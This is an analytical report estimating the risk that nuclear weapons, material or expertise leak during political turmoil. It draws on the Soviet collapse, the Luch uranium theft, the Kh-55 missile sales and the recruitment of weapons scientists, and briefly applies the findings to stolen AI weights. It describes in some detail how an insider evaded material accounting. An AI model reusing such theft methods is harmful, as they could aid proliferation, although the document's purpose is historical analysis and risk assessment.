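The count is zero only if a loss means that somebody carried off a warhead. Feaver, another commentator in Sokolski and Tertrais, treats the change of allegiance in Ukraine as a partial loss, because Moscow believed it could no longer carry out the withdrawals it had planned. Counting Ukraine as one loss in twelve raises Laplace's estimate to 14 percent and the upper bound to 34 percent.

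Rival claims to the weapons, or to the authority to fire them, were more common still, arising in at least five of the twelve episodes: Algiers, both Chinese cases, the August coup and Ukraine. That count puts the chance of such a dispute in the next episode at 6/14, or 43 percent. Commentators don't always distinguish these outcomes. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) lists Pakistan among the countries where people tried and failed to commandeer nuclear weapons during upheaval. But Feaver reviewed Khan's history of the Pakistani programme and found no public evidence of a close call there like those in the other three countries.

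The method is unreliable for stolen material. Bunn points out that the known thefts were of uranium and plutonium, not weapons, and did not happen in the middle of political turmoil. A forecaster who counted only the twelve episodes of turmoil would record no thefts, arrive at the same 7 percent, and miss about twenty well-documented cases.

However, Bunn's claim depends on when turmoil ends. He reprints the International Atomic Energy Agency's list of confirmed incidents from 1993 to 2007, and fifteen of them involved deliberate theft or smuggling. Ten of those fifteen came to light between May 1993 and June 1995, soon after the Soviet breakup. So turmoil may well endanger material, but with a delay and over several years. If so, forecasters should count the years of weak control at each site.

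### How close the close calls were

When a disaster has never happened, most of the evidence about its likelihood comes from near misses. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares a year without nuclear war to a coin that lands on tails. A coin that wobbles on its edge before landing on tails is more worrying than one that drops flat. His example is Concorde, which had no fatal accident until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before then, the fleet's tyres had burst at ten to a hundred times the rate of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those bursts had pierced a tank, so anyone who had counted these incidents could have seen the danger before the crash.

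The same reasoning applies to custody, because stealing a warhead also takes several steps. Somebody has to want it, reach the site, get past the guards and leave with it. Several factions wanted one. The crowd at Baku reached the runway, though its intentions are uncertain.

To turn this into a number, a forecaster has to judge how close each episode came to a theft. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Baku had a one in ten chance of ending with a stolen weapon, Algiers and the Cultural Revolution one in twenty each, and the other nine none. That gives 0.2 expected losses in twelve episodes, or slightly under 2 percent per episode. This estimate is well below Laplace's 7 percent, but it depends entirely on the historical judgments.

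Historians disagree on those judgments. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war but declined to estimate how close any of them came, because experts differ so much. In the submarine case, for example, Hellman thinks 25 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used, since one of the two officers in the argument wanted to fire. Baum and colleagues cite another account, in which the captain never came close to firing. If that account is correct, the chance was much lower than 25 percent.

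Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviewed dozens of alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents and rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been careful. *Too Close for Comfort*, from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues instead that the world has been lucky and that individuals have several times averted disaster, often by disobeying their instructions. Both give much of the credit to the people involved, but they disagree about whether such people can be relied on in the future.

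Pauly and Sagan propose settling this case by case with three questions: how close the incident came to a theft or an unauthorised use, whether planning or luck prevented it, and whether the organisation changed its procedures afterwards. The answers for Algiers are mixed, because the outcome depended on General Thiry's choice, which nobody had planned for, but the rebels would have gained a device they could not readily use. China did change its procedures, if Stokes is right that its leaders learned from the Cultural Revolution to keep warheads under tight central control. After August 1991 Moscow broke up the KGB but left the launch consoles with the same three offices, so it fixed only part of the problem.

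Feaver sorts the evidence by what optimists and pessimists about nuclear control had predicted. In the Soviet case he finds eight points in the pessimists' favour, including small errors with large consequences and hurried fixes that created new risks. But he concedes that the case cannot settle the argument, because no catastrophe followed. The historian Gavin (2020), who thinks American policy has exaggerated nuclear dangers, would expect this. He notes in *How Dangerous?* that scholars still disagree about what caused the First World War, and that explaining why something never happened is harder.

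Most of Tertrais's 2017 survey concerns the risk that somebody would launch a weapon, so it bears on custody only indirectly. It does support modest skepticism about the more dramatic stories. But the three questions are more useful than a general verdict because they distinguish protections that somebody designed from those that happened to work.

### What forecasters expect

Nobody appears to have published an estimate in 2025 or 2026 of the chance that a nuclear state will lose custody of a weapon during a coup. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) deals instead with wars between nuclear states. *US think tank war games Putin death, invasion of NATO state* (Cook, 2026) describes a scenario, released by RAND's European arm in November 2026, that opens with the death of Vladimir Putin in early 2027 but leads to a clash with NATO in 2030. RAND's experts called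 it "one possible pathway", not a prediction.

Forecasts of coups are easier to find. In January 2025, *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, put the chance at 33 percent for Pakistan, 25 for Russia, 10 for North Korea, 3 for Israel, 2 for China, and 1 each for the United States, Britain, France and India. If the nine risks are independent, the chance of at least one such coup is about 59 percent.

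These figures are uncertain. A play-money market with the same title and rules as the Metaculus question, *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, had Pakistan at 51 percent and Russia at 41 percent in 2025. That implies a 71 percent chance of a coup in at least one of the two countries, compared with 50 percent on Metaculus. Another play-money market, *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025*, still had both countries at 6 percent after Madagascar's coup that October, with less than three months of the year left. That would be more than 20 percent a year, so small percentages on such markets deserve little weight. The LSE students also found that researchers can measure the conditions that make a coup more likely but cannot predict when one will happen.

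The forecasts are also limited to successful coups, leaving out the failed coups, mutinies and breakups, which did more to put command of the weapons in doubt. Only one of the twelve episodes, Musharraf's in 1999, was a successful coup, and it was among the least disruptive to control of the weapons.

The closest thing to a forecast of lost custody comes from Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. In the spring of 2024 they asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a non-state actor was to test or obtain a nuclear weapon before 2030. The median expert answered 1 percent and the median superforecaster 0.3 percent. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.002 to 5 percent.

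The twelve episodes can be used to check these answers, as long as we distinguish rates from probabilities, as Baum and colleagues urge. Twelve episodes since 1961 is about one every five and a half years, so we would expect roughly one in the survey's window. Laplace's rule would then put the chance of a stolen weapon at about 7 percent, seven times the experts' median and more than twenty times the superforecasters'. The real gap is wider, because the survey question also covers thefts in calm times and weapons that a group builds for itself.

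Twelve clean episodes are too few to show who is right. Such a run would have a 41 percent chance of happening if the true risk were 7 percent per episode and an 89 percent chance if it were 1 percent, so it favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 percent would take about 300 clean episodes, or some 1,600 years at the past rate.

Forecasters who go below Laplace's figure are relying on other knowledge, such as how warheads are guarded and locked and how hard they are to move unnoticed. That seems reasonable, and a few percent per episode is a defensible starting estimate of the chance that a warhead is stolen. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for skilled forecasting comes mostly from questions with horizons of one to six months, and nobody has tested that skill on events this rare.

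### Holdings that can be copied

For a state holding stolen AI weights or hacking tools, the most useful part of this record is how often turmoil occurs, because coups and mutinies do not depend on which capabilities a state has. A forecaster would still have to choose the right countries for comparison, since a state capable of stealing frontier weights may be more like China (2 percent on Metaculus) than Pakistan (33 percent).

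The record of zero losses is a much weaker guide to what would happen to AI weights. Some of the warheads' protection was physical. The device at Reggan needed the machinery in its firing tower, and Ukraine lacked the arming codes, whereas a copied file of weights would work for anyone with enough hardware. Leaders' attention also helped protect the weapons. Feaver observes that in each crisis the leaders focused on where the weapons were and who had them, partly because control of them had become a symbol of who governed. A government struggling to survive might not think about a file at a research institute.

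The most serious difference between weapons material and AI weights is that stolen weights are harder to detect, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. Theft can be hard to rule out even for material that inspectors can weigh. The US Department of Energy reported in 1996 that 2.8 tons of American plutonium were officially unaccounted for. Bunn thinks none of it was stolen, but the accounts were so poor that nobody will ever be sure.

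In the formula for hidden losses, this means a low *d*, the share of losses that outsiders would hear about. If *d* is below about 22 percent, twelve episodes with no reported loss are compatible with a loss in every one. Anyone who copied the weights would also have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would prompt the original holder to look for the copy. A forecaster would learn more from access logs, or from a copy turning up elsewhere, than from a long run of coups with no reported losses.

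## Theft of nuclear material and missiles after the Soviet collapse

In the spring of 1992, while Russia was still collecting nuclear warheads from its neighbours, workers at its nuclear plants began stealing uranium. Over the next three years, bomb-usable material went missing from fuel factories, research institutes and naval stores, and some of it reached Munich and Prague. A few years later, arms dealers took nuclear-capable cruise missiles out of Ukraine.

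### Why material leaked when warheads did not

The Soviet Union protected its uranium and plutonium more against foreign spies and commandos than against theft by its own workers, who had nobody to sell to and could not freely travel abroad. Sokov, in his chapter for Sokolski and Tertrais, writes that the material had military value but almost no financial value. The market reforms of 1992 gave it a price. Russians could now travel and trade, and the government had little idea what they earned. Inflation reached an estimated 2,200 percent that year, and nuclear workers, who had been well paid by Soviet standards, lost their savings. Guards at weapons sites went months without pay, according to Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

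Warhead guards lived through the same inflation, but one directorate of the defence ministry looked after the warheads, which were bulky and had serial numbers. By contrast, technicians at many sites handled uranium, often as a powder they could carry home in a pocket. The plants tracked it on paper and expected to lose some in processing.

### The theft at Luch

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, stole highly enriched uranium (HEU) from the Luch research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, where he had worked for more than 25 years. He weighed out HEU for the research teams and also kept the accounts that might have exposed him. In 1996 he described the theft to the American television series Frontline, which got his first name wrong in the interview's title, *Yuri Smirnov*.

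He got the idea from a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium. Starting in May 1992, he would wait until his colleagues went out to smoke, then pour 50 to 70 grams of uranium powder into a glass sample vial. He wiped the vial clean, checked it with a Geiger counter, wrapped it in paper and put it in his pocket. At home he emptied it into a jar on his balcony. The next day he took the vial back to the plant and threw it in with the waste for burning. Nobody searched bags, and the gates had no radiation detectors. Camp puts the number of thefts at 25 to 30.

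Luch's records did not reveal the theft because the plant wrote off up to 3 percent of its material as "irretrievable loss". Smirnov spilled less than the rules allowed and kept the difference. By Camp's figures he took about 1 percent of the plant's material, which implies a total of roughly 150 kilograms and a permitted loss of about 4.5 kilograms. A thief who spilled nothing could therefore have taken three times as much as Smirnov without exceeding the limit. Camp thinks a rule requiring two people to be present at all times would probably have exposed or stopped him.

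Smirnov stopped in September, partly because he had passed the 1,200 grams in the article and partly because his nerves were failing. He had no buyer, so he planned to leave the uranium in a locker at a Moscow railway station and walk around the city, dropping hints at the offices of Russian and foreign firms. He hoped for at most $500, about two years' pay, to buy a refrigerator and a stove.

On 9 October Smirnov put the uranium, wrapped in sheets of lead, in a wheeled bag and went to catch the train. On the platform he stopped to greet some neighbours, who had stolen batteries from the factory where they worked. The police came for the neighbours and took Smirnov too. When they noticed the lead, he told them what was inside, and they moved as far away as they could in the small room. Investigators weighed the uranium at 1,538 grams. A court gave him three years' probation.

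### What the police recovered

Smirnov's jar held about a twentieth of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Scientific American's *The Real Threat of Nuclear Smuggling* (1996) estimated that 1,600 to 1,700 tons of plutonium would make as many as 200,000 bombs, or about 8 kilograms each. The table compares the largest recoveries of the early 1990s with those two figures. The recovered amounts come from the IAEA's list, which Bunn reprints, and from Potter and Sokova's *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (2002), a review of smuggling from the former Soviet states.

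| Place and date of recovery | Material | Share of one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, October 1992 | 1.5 kg uranium, 90% enriched | 6% |
| Andreyeva Guba naval base, July 1993 | 1.8 kg uranium, 36% enriched | 3% |
| St Petersburg, March 1994 | 3.0 kg uranium, 90% enriched | 11% |
| Sevmorput naval shipyard, June 1994 | 4.5 kg uranium, 20% enriched | 4% |
| Munich airport, August 1994 | 363 g plutonium | 5% |
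| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg uranium, 88% enriched | 10% |
| Moscow, June 1995 | 1.7 kg uranium, 21% enriched | 1% |

The uranium in the table adds up to about a third of what one bomb needs, and three of the six lots would need further enrichment first. Even the Luch figure is uncertain, because Potter and Sokova mention an IAEA analyst who put the enrichment at 45 percent, which would halve that lot's contribution.

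The St Petersburg case accounts for the largest share but has some of the weakest evidence. Russia reported it to the IAEA, but Potter and Sokova found no reports of a prosecution, and some Russian analysts suspect that officials invented or altered the case to have something to report. A Moscow Times article from the time gives it a little more support, reporting that prosecutors had accused an employee of a fuel plant near Elektrostal, identified only as Shevelyov, of stealing two kilograms in the spring of 1992 and sending his son to St Petersburg two years later to sell it.

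Most of the thieves were no better than Smirnov at finding customers. In Munich, as in most of the cases between 1992 and 1995, the buyers were undercover German police. At Sevmorput, a suspect's brother asked a colleague to help him find a buyer, and the colleague told the authorities. An anonymous tip led the Czech police to a parked car. The authorities seem to have discovered the loss themselves only at Andreyeva Guba, where they noticed on the day of the theft that fuel rods, which a guard can count, were missing.

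The IAEA's list for 1993 to 2007 has 18 incidents, of which 15 were deliberate and three were accidental losses. Five of the deliberate cases involved less than a gram, but Bunn counts them because smugglers often claim to be carrying a sample from a larger stock. The list omits Luch and the two naval thefts, which Russia never confirmed to the agency. Cases like these bring Bunn's total to about 20. He adds that the US government considers a significant number of other cases confirmed but keeps them classified.

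Estimates of the total weight differ even more. For 1993 to 2001, the IAEA's figure was 8.73 kilograms, while a Stanford University database listed over 40. Potter and Sokova's cases add up to about the same as Stanford's, but they include 18.5 kilograms from a plot in the Chelyabinsk region that failed before any material left the plant. If this uranium was weapons-grade, the group of employees behind the plot would have taken two thirds of the amount needed for a bomb in a single theft. Russia's security service announced the case two days before the annual holiday honouring the secret services, and some Russian researchers think its local branch invented the story to impress headquarters.

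### Georgia, Moldova and the database since

The later seizures were much smaller. Police in Georgia caught smugglers with about 170 grams of HEU in 2003, 80 grams in 2006 and 18 grams in 2010. In June 2011 Moldova arrested six people over 4.4 grams of weapons-grade uranium. They claimed to have access to nine kilograms and wanted $31 million for it. Moldovan officials believed that members of the ring still at large had one kilogram. Bunn considers this potentially the most serious case in years, because a real buyer seems to have been involved and to have escaped.

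A former policeman had brought the Moldovan sample to the capital, Chisinau, in a blue shopping bag. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, it was the third sample in more than a decade that appeared to come from the same restricted military site in Russia. One thief could have been trying to sell a hidden stock since the 1990s, or the site could have kept losing material, but no outsider has established which.

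News reports about nuclear theft usually cite the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which covers much more than bomb material. The database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), 359 of them, or 8 percent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use, and only 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which thieves often take for scrap. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that the database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, nearly 55 percent of them during authorised transport.

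Incidents reported to the IAEA rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the agency attributes the rise to states reporting old incidents late. It judged that only three of the 2024 incidents were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2025). Nuclear Engineering International reports that incidents involving nuclear material have been declining. But these figures depend on what governments choose to report, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

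The agency now says the last seizure of kilograms of potentially weapons-usable material was in 1994, although its older list includes 1.7 kilograms of uranium found in Moscow in June 1995. It may now date that case by the theft, which took place in May 1994, or leave it out because the uranium's enrichment was low.

### Days of crisis and years of decay

Bunn claims that the known thefts did not happen amid political turmoil. This seems to conflict with Sokov's account, in which the danger from insiders rose sharply in the last years of the Soviet Union and immediately after its collapse. The dates of the thefts are a better test than the dates of the seizures, which cannot settle the question because thieves often kept the material for years.

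Six of the thefts have at least an approximate date. Uranium that later turned up in a bank vault in Vilnius left a Russian institute in early 1992. Shevelyov allegedly stole uranium that spring, and Smirnov began stealing in May. The naval thefts took place in July and November 1993, and the uranium seized in Moscow in 1995 left its plant in May 1994. All six dates fall within two and a half years of the Soviet breakup, but none falls during the August 1991 coup or the fighting in Moscow in October 1993.

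Bunn is therefore right about the days of crisis and Sokov about the years that followed. They disagree less than it seems, because Sokov himself blames the failure of Russia's material controls on the economic transition rather than political turmoil. Although the thefts of early 1992 overlapped with the quarrel between Russia and Ukraine over the warheads, nobody disputed who ran Luch. Smirnov stole because his pay had become worthless, and nobody was watching to stop him.

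Smugglers in the next decade may also have been selling material stolen in those few years. Sokov thinks the uranium seized in Georgia in 2006 was a sample from a much larger batch stolen years earlier and hidden. A Russian official suggested something similar about 3.7 kilograms of uranium that a resident of Elektrostal reportedly tried to sell in 2000.

One loss fits Bunn's claim less well. In 1992 war broke out in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, where a physics institute in Sukhumi had up to two kilograms of 90 percent HEU in its inventory that year. When Russian inspectors regained access in 1997, the uranium was gone, and Potter and Sokova could not establish where it went. A senior official of the institute first said there had been only 655 grams, which had been recovered in Poland. He later said this was only his own laboratory's share. Georgia never reported the loss to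 the IAEA. If somebody stole the uranium during the fighting, this was one of the few thefts in which the material was never recovered.

Bunn argues more broadly that complacency matters more than turmoil, and he has a strong example from a country at peace. In the 1960s, records from a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, suggested that hundreds of kilograms of HEU were missing. At the time, the US government set no security rules for companies that held such material, because it assumed they would protect anything so valuable. Bunn thinks the plant's senior managers probably stole a large amount for Israel, though he doubts that anyone will ever know for sure. If he is right, one American company lost far more HEU than was taken in all the known post-Soviet thefts combined.

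### The cruise missiles sold from Ukraine

Smugglers of the Kh-55 cruise missile worked on a larger scale and had better connections. Soviet bombers carried the missile, which has a range of about 3,000 kilometres and can deliver a 200-kiloton nuclear warhead. Ukraine inherited roughly a thousand of these missiles. In March 2005 a new Ukrainian government confirmed that smugglers had sent some to China and Iran, without warheads.

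The number of missiles Ukraine exported is disputed. The foreign ministry counted 12, with six going to China in early 2000 and six to Iran in mid-2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Admits Missile Transfers*. Prosecutors counted 18, including 12 for Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, Iran Missile Sales Confirmed*. Ukraine's security service said it had blocked the export of eight more.

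The dealers forged papers that gave Russia as the destination, which was plausible because Ukraine had agreed in 1999 to send Russia some of its missiles. Ukraine eventually transferred 582 and destroyed another 483 with American help. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Under Kuchma, Ukraine Sent Missiles to Iran and China*, official records falsely listed the smuggled missiles as destroyed, and the defence ministry had never inventoried what it inherited. Like Smirnov, who hid his theft in the losses his plant expected, the dealers hid theirs among weapons that Ukraine was getting rid of anyway.

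This may not have been leakage. An aide to the prosecutor-general blamed an international criminal group and said the state was not involved. Hryhoriy Omelchenko, the member of parliament who exposed the sales, said that Leonid Kuchma, the president at the time, had approved them and that documents proved it. One of the accused, Vladimir Yevdokimov, was a former security service officer who had run a state-owned air freight company. Either Kuchma approved the deal and Ukraine sold the missiles secretly, or people inside the state or close to it used its paperwork to steal them.

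Yevdokimov's lawyer, who had an interest in playing down the sale, said the buyers had received rubbish. He said the missiles dated from 1987, had a service life of eight years, and lacked parts and the technical documents needed to use them. American officials were also less worried about the missiles being fired than about what engineers could learn from them. They told the Arms Control Association that China stood to gain more than Iran because its cruise missile programme was further along. An expired missile may be nearly as useful as a working one to a buyer who wants to copy the design.

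### The loose-nukes forecasts

In December 1991 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said on television that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could still escape their control. Allison (2018) quotes the remark in *Nuclear Terrorism*, an article on why such fears had not come true. No credible evidence has emerged that even one warhead went missing. One reason is that the Soviet army had already pulled the tactical weapons out of most of the republics by the time Cheney spoke.

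In 1997 Alexander Lebed reported that portable nuclear devices, or "suitcase bombs", were missing. As far as anyone can tell, this was a false alarm. His claim started with a report that the separatist government of Chechnya possessed such devices. Sokov points out that they have a short shelf life, so a stolen one would have needed refurbishing to stay usable.

Allison's own forecast was about terrorists stealing a bomb or building one from stolen material. In a 2004 book he judged it more likely than not that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years, unless governments did much more to prevent it. He bet colleagues $51 against $49 that it would happen before the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 he renewed the forecast, putting the odds at 51 percent or higher by the end of 2024. That date has also passed without a nuclear attack by terrorists.

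Allison argued in 2018 that we learn very little from a single failed prediction, just as we learn little from one toss about whether a coin is slightly weighted. He is right about the arithmetic. If the risk was 51 percent per decade, the chance of two decades in a row without an attack was about one in four. A sceptic who had put the risk at 1 percent per decade would have given that outcome a 98 percent chance. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic's estimate by about four to one, which is useful evidence but not decisive.

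In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison calls the political scientist John Mueller the most vocal of the sceptics. Much of the smuggling record supports their doubts. The known thieves were mostly amateurs who stole far less than a bomb's worth and then could not find a genuine buyer. Journalists also exaggerated. In 2001 newspapers reported seizures of "weapons-grade" uranium in Georgia and Turkey, but the uranium turned out to be low-enriched and useless for a bomb. On this reading, there was never much of a market, and forecasters mistook the sellers' hope of finding buyers for evidence of demand.

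Allison replies that governments made an attack less likely through the campaign against al-Qaeda, the removal of all weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and security upgrades in Russia that the United States helped pay for. This is a fair defence of his 2004 forecast, which assumed that governments would not do much more, but not of his 2018 forecast. By then he already knew about these measures and still thought an attack more likely than not.

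Weak demand, clumsy thieves and luck do more than the upgrades to explain why stolen material didn't lead to a bomb in the first few years after the Soviet collapse. Sokov writes that Russia's new control systems took many years to complete, and material remained vulnerable in the meantime. If serious buyers had been looking in 1992 or 1993, they might have found Smirnov or someone like him before the police did.

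The upgrades are a more plausible explanation for the scarcity of confirmed cases after 1995. Potter and Sokova could confirm no significant theft or smuggling case between mid-1995 and 1998, except possibly Sukhumi, and some analysts at the time credited foreign assistance. Others suspected that smugglers had become better at avoiding the police. Inflation had also slowed by then, so a technician with access to uranium had less reason to panic than Smirnov did in 1992.

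## Where the Soviet weapons scientists went

Smirnov had to carry his uranium past a gate, but a weapons scientist could leave with knowledge that no inspector could measure. Schweitzer (2000), in *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower*, estimated that about 60,000 former Soviet specialists had skills that a foreign weapons programme might want. About 30,000 came from the aerospace industry, 20,000 from the nuclear complex and 10,000 from the chemical and biological institutes. In the early 1990s, officials in Washington usually put the number at about 500, because they counted only people who could lead a programme. Schweitzer thought this was far too low. He argued that most of the governments that might recruit these specialists already had programme leaders and wanted engineers and technicians who could solve particular problems.

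In 1992 newspapers predicted that Soviet weapons scientists would leave in large numbers. As far as anyone can tell, few went to the countries that worried the US government, but even those few may have been enough to matter.

### Biopreparat and its collapse

In 1973, a year after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, its leader Leonid Brezhnev secretly ordered a larger programme to make them. The order led to Biopreparat, an agency that passed for a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. According to *Russia Biological Overview*, a history by NTI, an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, Biopreparat also did real pharmaceutical work, which helped hide its weapons work. Its civilian front let its scientists deal with Western colleagues without raising much suspicion.

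NTI estimates that Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, including about 9,000 key scientists and engineers. It counts about 38 Biopreparat facilities in 1990, not all of which worked on weapons. The whole programme, including the institutes of the defence and agriculture ministries, employed about 65,000 people. These figures are approximate because much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from one man, Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992.

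Some recruits did not know they were working on weapons. The director of one biological institute told Smithson (1999), in an interview for *Toxic Archipelago*, that he took about two years to realise his research was part of a weapons project. Staff received subsidised housing, good health care and long holidays at exclusive resorts. Smithson's sources put salaries at about 25 percent above the Soviet average, or double the average for people who handled dangerous pathogens, though she calls the pay "astronomical".

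In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive biological weapons programme, and the government cut the institutes' budgets and stopped paying thousands of people. Vector, the main virus institute, lost about 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* (Tucker, 1999). The institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54 percent of its staff and 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates between 1990 and 1996. Some directors protected their best researchers by dismissing junior scientists and technicians. Even senior people earned only about $100 a month, and many did not receive even that after the rouble collapsed in August 1998.

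### How knowledge could leave

Emigration is the easiest channel to count. A Pentagon adviser estimated that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists, roughly 3 percent of its scientists and engineers, had left for the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of building biological weapons. Tucker thought that few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends for an alien culture, even for much better pay.

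A short trip avoids that problem, and Schweitzer thought most transfers would happen during visits abroad that the Russian authorities had approved. In 1996 a Russian research centre counted 4,084 researchers working abroad on contracts of more than three months. Schweitzer guessed that several hundred were in countries of concern, but the centre grouped these countries under "other" and counted researchers of every kind. Schweitzer also suspected that the security services would relax the secrecy rules if officials in Moscow liked the price, but a transfer of weapons knowledge that the government knowingly approved would not be leakage.

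Scientists could also help a foreign programme without leaving Russia. Tucker warned of "moonlighting by modem", meaning paid advice by email or fax, and of foreign agents who hired people through front companies. He named no confirmed case of moonlighting by modem, though it would be very hard to detect. Foreigners could also study in Russia. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the course in July 1998 on national security grounds.

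Documents and cultures can travel without an expert. Tucker feared that detailed production manuals were for sale, and a Russian magazine alleged in 1998 that officials had put the programme's archives into storage. He describes one theft of a culture, which comes from the memoir of Igor Domaradskij, who had helped to run the Obolensk institute. In 1984 a scientist moved from a military institute to Biopreparat and took a modified strain with him to use for his doctorate. He denied it, but the culture carried a marker unique to the military strain, and senior officials reportedly covered the matter up. The strain stayed inside the Soviet programme, so this wasn't leakage either, but if the story is true, a single employee got past Soviet security when it was at its strictest.

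### Iran's recruiters

The most detailed reports of recruiting concern Iran. In December 1998 the New York Times reported that Iranians had offered former bioweapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month, about four years' pay for a senior Russian scientist. Most of the scientists refused. The Iranian delegations usually talked about scientific exchanges or trade, but two Russians said the visitors had asked them outright to help make biological weapons.

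It is much less clear how many accepted. Tucker, citing the newspaper, writes that Russian scientists knew of at least five colleagues who had gone to work in Iran. Schweitzer, describing what appears to be the same reporting, writes that two people knew of a "half-dozen" colleagues who had travelled there. Travelling to Iran is not the same as taking a job there, and both figures are hearsay. The National Council of Resistance, an Iranian opposition group with an obvious interest in making the government look dangerous, claimed in January 1999 that Iran had signed up several Russians, some on one-year contracts.

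Schweitzer was visiting the same Russian institutes in late 1998 to arrange joint work on public health. A few months later he asked well-informed acquaintances in Tehran about the reports. They told him that Washington was paranoid, but also that Iran had to investigate modern weapons because of its neighbours. He thought Iran most likely wanted some capability it could use as circumstances required.

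Smithson called the former Soviet institutes an "ideal proliferation spawning ground". Three years later, Shalkovskyi's thesis, *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (2002), concluded that chemical and biological experts had left Russia only "to a very limited degree", although Iran and Syria had hired some. The thesis reviewed published literature, so it could not uncover recruitment that journalists had missed. But Tucker, who shared Smithson's alarm, also accepted that the predicted exodus had not happened, so the disagreement is mainly over how much harm a few experts could do.

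Buyers were not always interested. In March 1992 Domaradskij, desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he offered them to the president of Kalmykia, a republic inside Russia. By his own account, he heard back from neither.

### A weapons engineer in Iran and a missile team at the airport

The best-documented nuclear case is that of Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent much of his career at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two main Soviet weapons laboratories. He worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially helping to make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, a real business in which he specialised. In November 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert with Danilenko's background had probably helped Iran develop a high-explosive system of a kind useful in a nuclear weapon. The agency did not name the expert, but American researchers and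 newspapers soon identified him as Danilenko. He told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded Iran's nuclear programme.

Both descriptions of his work could be accurate, since the same knowledge of explosions serves both purposes. The IAEA had good evidence of his presence in Iran and the subjects of his lectures, but less evidence of what his hosts did with what he taught them. He had left the laboratory for business before he went to Iran, so guards and travel rules at Chelyabinsk-70 would not have stopped him. Schweitzer considered people who had already left their institutes a special problem for the same reason.

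North Korea tried to hire dozens of missile specialists at once from the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals, which had designed the Soviet navy's submarine-launched missiles. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped them at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for Pyongyang. Accounts of the group's size range from about 30 to more than 60, partly because some include family members and partly because there may have been more than one attempt.

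The officers may not have stopped everyone or everything. North Korea later built a missile that Western analysts trace to one of the Makeyev bureau's designs. It could have obtained drawings, parts or complete missiles instead of recruiting people, and it isn't clear from the public evidence which. Most of the launches failed when North Korea flight-tested the missile in 2016, which is roughly what one would expect if it had the design but too few of the people who had worked on it.

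### A survey of the temptation

Cases like these show only the scientists who were caught or noticed. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) used a survey to try to measure how many scientists would be open to an offer. Deborah Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber is a sociologist. The US State Department paid for the survey to evaluate the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research.

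*Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) describes a survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists. A Russian polling firm interviewed them between November 2002 and January 2003, mostly face to face at 20 institutes. The firm paid each person $10, and only 7.4 percent of those it contacted refused. The questions covered income, grant applications, morale, willingness to emigrate, reforms of Russian science and the duties of scientists.

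Of the scientists surveyed, 21 percent said they would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Among those who had received a Western grant, 12 percent said so, compared with 25 percent of the rest, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Experience of weapons research made no difference. Ball and Gerber noted in a conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that Russian grants did not reduce willingness.

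The researchers deliberately oversampled ISTC applicants and grant holders, then weighted the answers to match the wider population. Half of the people interviewed had held Western grants, so the overall figure without weighting would be 18.5 percent. A total of 21 percent would fit if grant holders made up about 31 percent of the weighted sample.

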